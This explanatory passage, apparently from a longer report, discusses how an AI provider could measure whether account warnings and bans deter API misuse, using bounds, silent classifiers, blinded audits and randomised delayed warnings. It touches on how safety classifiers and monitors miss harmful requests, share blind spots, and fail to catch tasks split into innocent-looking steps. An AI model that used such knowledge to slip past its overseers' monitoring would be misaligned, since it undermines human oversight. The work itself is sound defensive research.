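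The calculation assumes that a warning never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left. All 700 active warned accounts would then have stayed without a warning too. The 900 active unwarned accounts are a mixture of about 700 that would also have stayed after a warning and 200 that would have left. Nobody can tell which 200, so the analyst considers both extremes:

1. If none of the 200 misuse the model, all 180 misusers are among the 700 stayers, a rate of 25.7%. The effect of the warning is 14 − 25.7, or −11.7 points.
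2. If the 200 include all 180 misusers, the rate among the stayers is zero. The effect is 14 − 0, or +14 points.

For accounts that would stay active with or without a warning, the warning's effect is therefore somewhere between −11.7 and +14 percentage points. This range reflects only the uncertainty about who left, and chance variation would widen it.

The analyst can also count all 1,000 accounts in each group, including those that left. Misuse on the provider's service then falls by 8.2 points, from 18% of accounts to 9.8%. This figure requires no assumption about who left, and it may be enough for a provider concerned only with its own service. But counting this way treats everyone who left as having stopped misusing AI. If 82 of the extra 200 people who left carried on elsewhere, the warning would not have reduced the number of people misusing AI.

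### Can the analyst trust or narrow the range?

The assumption that warnings never make anyone stay is plausible for criminals, but less so for businesses. A warning email that explains puzzling error messages might keep a firm from moving to a competitor. OpenAI may also invite flagged users to apply for a programme that gives vetted professionals wider access, which could persuade a legitimate security researcher to stay. Lee calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable" when the analyst knows only who received the treatment, who remained and what they did.

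Without this assumption, the analyst knows only that at least 600 of every 1,000 accounts would stay either way, and has to allow for the least favourable 600 in each group. The range grows to between −30 and +16.3 points. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) replaces the assumption with a weaker, probabilistic one, but adds another about the shape of the distribution of outcomes.

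Data on what people did before the warning can narrow the range. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains how to trim separately for people with different characteristics. Suppose the totals are the same as before, and 200 accounts in each group had a record of heavy misuse and 800 had a record of light misuse.

| Earlier record | Not yet warned: active (misusing) | Warned: active (misusing) | Possible effect on stayers, in points |
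|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy misuse | 180 (126) | 100 (56) | −44 to +10 |
| Light misuse | 720 (54) | 600 (42) | −2 to +7 |
| Combined | 900 (180) | 700 (98) | −8.0 to +7.4 |

The range shrinks because the 200 accounts that left can no longer include every misuser. There were 126 misusers among the accounts with a heavy record, but only 80 accounts with a heavy record left. The analyst still can't say whether the warning helped.

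In some studies, the bounds are narrow enough to show the direction of an effect. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment on how people work with AI, in which the treatment made participants less likely to produce a document. The researchers trimmed 23.7% of the control group, about as much as in the example here. On one task, the estimated effect was −4.96 on the study's scale, with bounds from −7.01 to −3.34, so the treatment lowered the result regardless of who dropped out. On another task, the bounds included zero.

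The width of the estimated range depends on the difference between the groups' departure rates, not on how many people leave overall. At one point in Lee's study, wages were missing for 54% of people, yet he could place the programme's effect between 4.2% and 4.3%. A provider could therefore learn more by finding some of the warned users who left than by adding thousands of accounts to the study.

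Trimming does not correct for concealment. Suppose the provider detects 80% of misusing accounts in the unwarned group but only 50% in the warned group. The recorded rates of 20% and 14% then correspond to true rates of 25% and 28%. The warned accounts that stayed would be more likely to be misusing the model than the unwarned accounts.

### A classifier that triggers no sanctions

A provider could silently run another classifier over all traffic, including requests that its main system didn't flag. This classifier would never block a request or warn anyone, so users couldn't learn by trial and error what it catches.

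The silent classifier has to stay the same throughout the study. During Tuzhykov's tests, new releases of Tuteliq Detect came out almost daily. If the provider keeps the old requests, it can avoid the problem of changing releases by scoring all requests with one version at the end. A single release can also be inconsistent. When Tuzhykov ran the same cases three times on one release, 3.2% got inconsistent decisions, though this should add noise rather than bias the comparison between requests before and after a warning.

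If the analyst knows the classifier's error rates, it is possible to work back from flags to misuse. Let F be the share of requests it flags, r the share of harmful requests it catches and f the share of harmless requests it flags by mistake. The true share of harmful requests is then:

m = (F − f) / (r − f)

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B, an openly available safety classifier, caught 73.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.8% of harmless ones. If it flagged 10% of a group's requests before a warning and 8% after, correcting for these error rates would give estimated true misuse of 7.6% before and 4.7% after, a 38% drop compared with a 20% drop in flags.

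But that result assumes that users became no harder to catch. If r dropped to 50% after the warning, true misuse would still be 7.1%, a fall of 6%. Users have less reason to evade the silent classifier, but those who evade the one that triggers sanctions may evade the silent one too, without trying. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that 15 of 21 pairs of safety monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent.

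The provider could at least look for signs that a user's requests have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a method that detected 91.5% of changes in the text reaching a classifier, with false alarms in 5.6% of the comparison streams. An alarm soon after a warning would be a reason to check the account by hand, but it wouldn't show whether the user was hiding misuse or had started a harmless new project.

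If the second classifier detects someone planning an attack, the provider also can't ethically ignore it for the sake of the study. The provider could act on the most serious cases and record each one as misuse, but those users would then receive a sanction that wasn't part of the study's design.

### Human audits at random

A provider can use human reviewers to estimate its classifier's detection rate directly. It draws random requests from warned and unwarned accounts, including requests that no classifier flagged. It removes dates, flags and any mention of a warning, then asks reviewers which requests broke the rules. For each group, the share of these violations that the classifier had caught estimates its detection rate. Because the reviewers don't know who received a warning, they can't watch those users more closely, as moderators on ChangeMyView may have done.

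The main drawback is the amount of reading. Suppose 1% of requests are misuse and a warning reduces this to 0.8%. Reviewers would need to read about 35,000 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At a minute per request, the two groups would take almost 1,200 hours.

The provider can save time by sampling flagged requests more heavily, for example one in 10 flagged requests and one in 1,000 unflagged ones. Each violation found among the unflagged requests then counts as 1,000, so finding a few more or fewer by chance would change the estimate a lot. The misuse that the detector misses is in this less precise part of the sample.

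Reviewers also have to decide what counts as misuse. When Tuzhykov had one AI model write harmless near-copies of harmful messages, another model judged 38 of the 71 still harmful, so he had to tighten the instructions and try again. Real requests can be more ambiguous. If a user has split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, reviewers may need to read a whole week of the account's traffic to recognise the task. That makes the audit more expensive and exposes more of the customer's private work.

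### Following people to other accounts and providers

Linking accounts helps with both concealment and departures. Suppose the provider in the earlier example finds that 150 of the warned users who left are using other accounts on its service. It can now follow 850 warned users, which leaves only 50 of the 900 active unwarned accounts in doubt. If 14% of those warned users misuse the model, the possible effect narrows to between −7.2 and −1.3 points. The provider could then conclude that the warning reduced recorded misuse among the users it can follow.

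Comparing later misuse by warned and unwarned users requires searching equally hard for both groups' second accounts. Fraud teams naturally look for people they have already sanctioned. If they find warned users' second accounts but not those of unwarned users, the extra misuse they uncover will make the warning look less effective than it was. The provider could also link accounts wrongly. Two colleagues who share a payment card may look like one person, and the provider could blame one of them for what the other did.

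Providers would have to share data to follow people from one service to another. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about political posts in Kenya helped Anthropic find misuse, but tips concern people a provider already suspects. To measure displacement, the second provider would also have to look for the unwarned users. Suppose it finds 50 of the 1,000 warned users and 15 of the 1,000 unwarned users misusing its model, and none of them still misuse the first provider's model. Misuse across both services is then 14.8% among warned users and 19.5% among unwarned users. The reduction is 4.7 percentage points, compared with the 8.2 the first provider would have reported alone.

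The companies could compare coded payment details and share only totals, which would reveal less about each customer than exchanging names. The matching would still miss anyone who used different payment details at each company, and the two companies may define misuse differently. If they exchanged names, a customer banned by mistake at one company could be banned at the other too.

### What remains out of sight

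All these methods except the exchange of totals rely heavily on stored requests. If a provider doesn't retain a customer's requests, it can't score them again with a fixed classifier or give them to reviewers. A silent classifier could still run as the requests arrive, and the provider might keep a running count if its agreement with the customer allows that. But nobody could later check how much misuse the classifier had missed, so the chance of detection would remain unknown. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself. Because of its commitments on data retention, it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

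Some API requests also can't be linked to earlier ones. OpenAI says its misbehaviour monitor can check such requests individually but can't piece together the full sequence. An analyst looking for a harmful task split into harmless steps would presumably have the same difficulty. Excluding customers who send such requests would make the data cleaner, but the results would then apply only to customers who let the provider keep and connect their requests.

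None of these methods can detect misuse that moves to a downloaded model. An investigator may find a phishing campaign or a piece of malware, but usually can't trace it to a particular warned user, and certainly can't do so for a representative sample of them. The only safe estimate is therefore a range that covers every possibility. In the original example, anywhere from none to all of the 300 warned users and 100 unwarned users who left could be misusing another model. The warning's effect on the share of users misusing any AI model could then be anything from a fall of 18.2 percentage points to a rise of 21.8.

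## What study would answer the question for an AI API?

A provider could measure the effect of its warnings by randomly delaying some of them. When an account crossed a threshold for minor violations, software would randomly assign it to receive the usual warning email either immediately or seven days later. Because the assignment is random, users in the two groups would have similar offences, temperaments, deadlines and unfinished tasks on average. During those seven days, only the first group would have been warned, so any difference in what the groups attempted, beyond chance, would be an effect of the warning.

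### Running the trial

The provider would keep blocking harmful requests in both groups. OpenAI already runs checks that can withhold an unsafe answer whether or not the customer gets an account warning. Blocking would limit what users obtain, so the trial would measure what they attempt.

The study would also measure the effect of a warning on top of those blocks. A user whose requests keep failing may expect a harsher penalty and become more careful before any warning email arrives, which would shrink the warning's estimated effect. To limit this, the provider should word its block messages neutrally and identically for both groups. Under its general procedure, OpenAI returns an error when it sends the warning email, so the waiting group shouldn't get that error before its warning.

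The provider would exclude from the trial anyone suspected of working on weapons, child exploitation, threats of violence or functioning malware, and sanction them as usual. If an account in the waiting group moved on to something of that kind, the provider would act immediately. The analyst would still keep the account in the waiting group and count it as having misused the model again, because dropping one of the group's worst accounts would make the warning look less effective than it was.

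Accounts that appear to belong to the same actor should go into the same group. Otherwise, the actor could read the warning on one account and change how it uses the other.

The main outcome is the share of accounts in each group that attempt another violation within seven days. The analyst would calculate bounds on the effect to account for customers who leave, and reviewers who don't know which accounts received a warning would audit the classifier. The provider should publish its hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, as Yildirim and colleagues did for their Twitter experiment.

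The comparison ends after a week because the waiting group then gets its warning, so it can't show whether an effect lasts longer. This matters because the effect on Twitter had disappeared within a month. The provider could have a small third group wait 28 days, but such a long delay would be harder to justify.

### Which gap shows behaviour without a sanction?

A sanctioned customer may go through three periods, and only one of them shows what offenders do when nobody has warned them.

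| Period | What the user has been told | What behaviour in this period shows |
|---|---|---|
| Violation to warning | At most, that some requests failed | How offenders behave without a warning |
| Warning to cut-off | That the provider has noticed and may end access | How they respond to the warning |
| After cut-off | That access has ended | Nothing about deterrence, because they can't use the account |

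The delayed-feedback design uses the gap between violation and warning. The "usually seven days" in OpenAI's procedure falls between warning and cut-off, so it can't serve as the period without a sanction. The account is still open and the dates are easy to find, but the user already knows about the threat.

Suppose 20% of offenders would attempt another violation within a week if they received no warning, but only 14% do so after a warning. The provider then revokes their access for a week, and 12% try again in the week after it returns. If the analyst uses the warned week as the baseline, the warning and revocation together seem to have reduced misuse by 2 percentage points. The true reduction is 8 points, and 6 of them came after the warning but before the revocation.

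The error can also go the other way. A customer who expects to lose access on Friday may hurry to finish a spam campaign on Thursday. The warning would then increase misuse that week, making a later fall look too large.

OpenAI's procedure doesn't specify how long after a violation the warning usually goes out. The trial would warn half the accounts at once and the other half after seven days. A seven-day gap also fits the usual deadline for complying, because customers warned at once wouldn't lose access for ignoring the email until the week of measurement was over. But deadlines vary, and one OpenAI warning from 2025 gave customers 14 days. A provider that cuts customers off in less than a week would have to shorten the trial to match.

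### How many accounts would it take?

Let p₁ be the share of accounts that misuse the model again without a warning and p₂ the share that do so after one. The number of accounts needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, the provider would need about 900 accounts in each group (7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025).

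That assumes the 15% already allows for people who never see the email. If the warning lowers the rate to 15% only among those who read it, and 60% read it during the week, the whole group's rate falls only to 17%. The provider would then need about 2,600 accounts in each group. Showing the warning where developers are likely to see it, such as the page where they manage their keys, could take less effort than recruiting the extra accounts.

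Rare outcomes require far larger samples. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% would require about 35,000 accounts in each group. A provider might see rates this low if it studied one uncommon kind of violation or included accounts that had barely misused the model.

The calculation changes again if the provider wants to study end users. A warning goes to the whole organisation, so the provider has to put all of an organisation's end users in the same group. Those end users also resemble one another. They use the same product, and their employer or supplier may filter all their requests after a warning. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between organisations. With m end users in each organisation and a correlation of ρ, the required number of end users increases by a factor of:

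1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each organisation has 20 end users in the study and the correlation is 0.2. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so each group needs about 4,330 end users instead of 900, spread across about 217 organisations. With 200 end users in each organisation, the provider would still need about 184 organisations per group, because the extra people add little information about their organisation beyond what the first 20 provide.

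The provider also has to tell those end users apart, which depends on the customer sending safety identifiers. These are optional at OpenAI, and firms that send them may be more careful than those that don't, so the results might not apply to careless firms.

A large provider could probably find 1,800 suitable accounts easily, since Anthropic bans millions of accounts a year. Finding 434 organisations that each have 20 end users with minor violations could take much longer.

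### What if the provider refuses to randomise?

A queue for human review can create similar delays by accident. If a provider's reviewers have to approve each warning and several of them fall ill, cases that arrive that week might wait five days instead of one. The analyst could then use the delayed-feedback design to compare accounts warned after one day with accounts still waiting.

The delay has to be unrelated to how serious the case is. Many review teams would sensibly deal with the worst cases first, so the analyst should compare only cases with the same severity score and priority. Cases from Friday evening may also wait until Monday, and people who misuse a model on Friday evening may differ from those who do it on Tuesday morning. It would be better to compare Friday-evening cases from a week when the queue was long with those from a week when it was short.

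Unlike Srinivasan and colleagues, an AI provider can record why each case was delayed. It can also check whether accounts with longer delays had a different history of misuse before the violation. If they did, the delay was probably not accidental.

Differences between reviewers offer another natural experiment. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a study by Green and Winik of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003. The court assigned defendants to judges at random, and some judges tended to give longer sentences than others. Comparing defendants across judges therefore helps separate the effect of a sentence from differences between the people who receive it. The study measured whether the police arrested each person again within four years.

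A provider could assign borderline cases to reviewers at random in the same way. Suppose strict reviewers send a warning in 70% of cases and lenient ones in 50%, and a warning lowers the chance of further misuse from 20% to 15%. The rate of later misuse would be 16.5% among the strict reviewers' cases and 17.5% among the lenient ones'. Dividing this 1-point difference by the 20-point difference in warnings gives the warning's true effect, a 5-point reduction. But detecting the 1-point difference would take about 22,000 cases per group, compared with 900 in the trial. The method also fails if strict reviewers do anything else differently, such as limiting an account's access as well as sending a warning.

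The other fallback is to compare accounts just above and just below the threshold for a warning, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did on Facebook. This works best if the provider bases the decision on a finely graded score. If it warns accounts at their sixth flagged request, the closest comparison is with accounts that have five, and one flagged request can be a meaningful difference. Many of the accounts with five will also reach six within days and get a warning. The analyst could still compare accounts by which side of the threshold they started on, but the two groups would soon have received much the same treatment.

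A trial could also include everyone between the minor and severe thresholds, rather than just borderline accounts. It could then show whether warnings work less well on the heavier offenders in that range.

### What can mistaken sanctions show?

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. According to its status page, an issue "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) logs the first status update at 13:26 UTC that day and the last at 06:16 the next morning. On OpenAI's developer forum, Kanon0917's *Account Suspension Appeal* also refers to June 5. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complains of being caught in the mass suspension, and an OpenAI employee who replied dated it to July 5, presumably a slip.

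The event looks like a useful natural experiment. No new violation led to these suspensions, so they didn't follow a burst of anger or an unusually bad week that would have passed anyway. A change in behaviour afterwards would be easier to attribute to the suspension.

But people who follow the rules rarely misuse the API, so a suspension can't reduce their misuse by much. Suppose 1,000 innocent people lose their accounts for a day, and in a normal week 2 of them would send a rule-breaking request. Even if the suspension deters all of them, the number can fall only from 2 to 0. That drop can't show how many of 1,000 real offenders would stop, when 200 of them would otherwise offend again.

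An innocent user who is suspended and then gets an apology also learns that the provider makes mistakes, whereas an offender who loses access may conclude that it is good at catching misuse. The suspensions were short, too. OpenAI announced that it had restored access less than six hours after its first update, although it later found more affected users.

The mistaken suspensions may have included some people who really were misusing the models. OpenAI could compare suspended accounts that had earlier violations with similar accounts that stayed open. The comparison would be fair only if the fault hit accounts more or less at random, and the status updates don't explain its cause. The suspended offenders would also have learned that the suspension was an error, which might reassure them.

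Outsiders can't do this analysis from complaints on the forum, because they can't tell who was innocent. OpenAI told Madbaron that it had imposed the ban a day before the mass suspension and that its staff had reviewed the case by hand. Kanon0917 reported being banned at 17:53 UTC, well after the status page had first declared the affected services recovered. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified reports of a later wave of closures on November 7, but those closures may also have been justified.

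An earlier mistake is more relevant to API customers. In March 2025, OpenAI emailed organisations a warning that their use of its services had produced many requests related to child exploitation, and gave them 14 days to comply. In *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI?!*, a staff member apologises for sending the warning "to too many organizations by mistake". One recipient was developing an unreleased app that summarised wine menus, and nobody had used the app's API key for 24 days.

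Recipients took the email seriously. One spent a lunch hour searching logs, others asked whether to cancel their keys, and several worried about losing access. Another appealed, but OpenAI upheld the warning and refused to consider further appeals. OpenAI later told at least one recipient that the warning had been a mistake, so a rejected appeal is poor evidence that a customer broke the rules.

These reactions suggest that a warning can make a responsible customer check quickly for a stolen key or a misbehaving product. They don't show how someone reacts when the accusation is true. A person who has been asking for phishing emails already knows what led to the warning.

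Mistaken sanctions are more useful for estimating how much legitimate use enforcement discourages. OpenAI could measure how many innocent organisations used the API less after the 2025 warning, compared with similar organisations that never received it. Some customers may leave altogether. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user affected by a later series of reported deactivations wanted to export their work and find a more reliable service. A provider deciding how readily to warn people needs to know how much legitimate use it would lose, as well as how warnings affect offenders.

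### Why does a permanent ban need a different study?

A banned account will have no further violations, whether its owner has stopped misusing AI or moved straight to another provider. Studying more accounts or following them for longer wouldn't help, because nobody can use an account once it is banned.

A provider could study temporary revocation instead. OpenAI already uses it for suspected cyber misuse, apparently for seven days. In a trial, accounts with borderline violations could get a warning, either alone or with a week's loss of access. The analyst would compare the two groups in the second week, when both have access. This would show whether a short loss of access deters people more than a warning alone, but the threat of a permanent ban may affect people differently.

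To study permanent bans, the provider has to find the same people elsewhere. Business verification could help. According to OpenAI's *API organization verification*, a business should be ready to provide its legal name, its address and, on request, a tax or registration number. If a banned company applied again with the same number, the provider could link the two accounts. A company that expected this could register a new business or buy access through a reseller, so the provider would mostly find careless companies.

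Even when a provider links a new account to a banned customer, the analyst has little to observe, because the provider will normally close the account at once. The analyst could count how many people come back and record what they attempt before the provider catches them. To see whether they would have kept misusing the model, the provider would have to leave their new accounts open, which would be hard to justify for anyone dangerous enough to have been banned.

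Successful appeals don't solve the problem. The provider can observe restored accounts, but it usually restores an account because it no longer believes the ban was justified.

### Is it ethical to delay a warning?

The researchers who studied ChangeMyView and Facebook objected to randomising removals on ethical grounds. Those objections are weaker here because the provider keeps blocking harmful requests from every user. A user who knew about the trial would gain little from being in the waiting group.

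Some harm would still get through because classifiers miss some harmful requests. Suppose 900 accounts wait a week for a warning that would have reduced the share misusing the model from 20% to 15%. The delay lets 45 more accounts misuse it. If each makes four attempts and the provider blocks 80% of them, the model answers 36 harmful requests that an immediate warning would have prevented. The provider has to judge whether that is acceptable for each kind of violation. It may well be acceptable for mass-produced fake reviews, but not for attempts to defraud people of their savings. The people who would receive the scam messages can't agree to the risk, whatever the account holder has accepted.

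The delay can also harm the customer. Someone whose key has been stolen would want to know immediately, as would the homework app's owners if their product had a fault. The provider should therefore exclude accounts that show signs of theft from the study. It should also not count violations from the waiting week towards a later ban, since it chose not to tell the customer about the problem.

Consent is more difficult, because if the provider explains the trial to each customer beforehand, the waiting group will know that a warning may be coming, and the comparison will lose much of its value. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on randomly chosen users. It describes the risk as usually minimal, but recommends informed consent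 or an explanation afterwards when the subject is sensitive or the test could be considered deceptive. A provider could announce in general terms that it varies the timing of its warnings, then tell participants the details after the trial.

An independent ethics board should review the plan, even if the law doesn't require it, because otherwise the company could approve its own experiment on people it suspects of wrongdoing. In medicine, some small changes to usual care count as quality improvement rather than research, and *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* suggests that randomisation doesn't necessarily turn an evaluation into research. A provider could argue that its study is also quality improvement, since it already sends some warnings late and only wants to choose which ones.

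Customers might object to the trial even if they would have accepted either policy alone. Psychologists disagree about how common this reaction is. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that people don't dislike a company's experiment more than they dislike its worst condition. They report that correcting a statistical problem in an earlier paper removed the apparent aversion in all seven scenarios they tested. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply to a later critique that the critique's own direct replication had found the aversion again. On either view, the provider has to be able to defend a seven-day delay as a policy in its own right, because randomising the delay won't make it acceptable to customers who would be outraged to learn that every warning took a week.

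The case for the trial is strongest if the result would change the provider's policy, because a provider that would keep the same policy regardless has no good reason to delay anyone's warning. If warnings deter few people and drive away many honest customers, the provider could send fewer of them and spend more on blocking. If they work well, it could rely less on closing accounts.

The provider could avoid delays by warning everyone immediately and randomising only the wording. One group might get a standard notice and the other an explanation of which requests broke the rules. This trial would be easier to defend, but it would show only which message works better. The results would look the same if both messages reduced misuse equally or if neither had any effect.

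### Who could run it?

Only the provider can change its official warnings and see all the requests that follow, so it would have to run the main trial. Outsiders can't copy the Twitter experiment, because without a public record of API requests they can't choose which customers to warn or measure what those customers do next.

Firms that build products on an API could run smaller trials on their own users. The firm behind the homework app could vary when it warns pupils, and it can see requests that its own filters stop before they reach the provider. A gateway operator such as Vercel relays requests to many providers. If it keeps suitable records, it could check whether a developer warned by one provider starts sending the same requests to another, which no single provider can do. It would lose track of anyone who left the gateway.

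A company has an interest in reporting that its safeguards work, so university researchers or a government safety institute could hold the list of which accounts were in which group and release it only after the provider had finalised its outcome data. They should also be free to publish an unfavourable result.

This needn't give outsiders access to customers' private requests. In the Facebook study, a collaboration between Meta and a Swiss university, the researchers worked with de-identified data and didn't view any individual's records. Srinivasan and colleagues released their data so that others could check how they had selected and matched the cases, but left out the text of the removed comments. An AI provider could similarly release each account's group, the dates of its warnings and its weekly number of violations, after removing anything that might identify the customer. Auditors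 would still have to read some requests under confidentiality agreements, because the weekly counts would leave out any violations the classifier missed.
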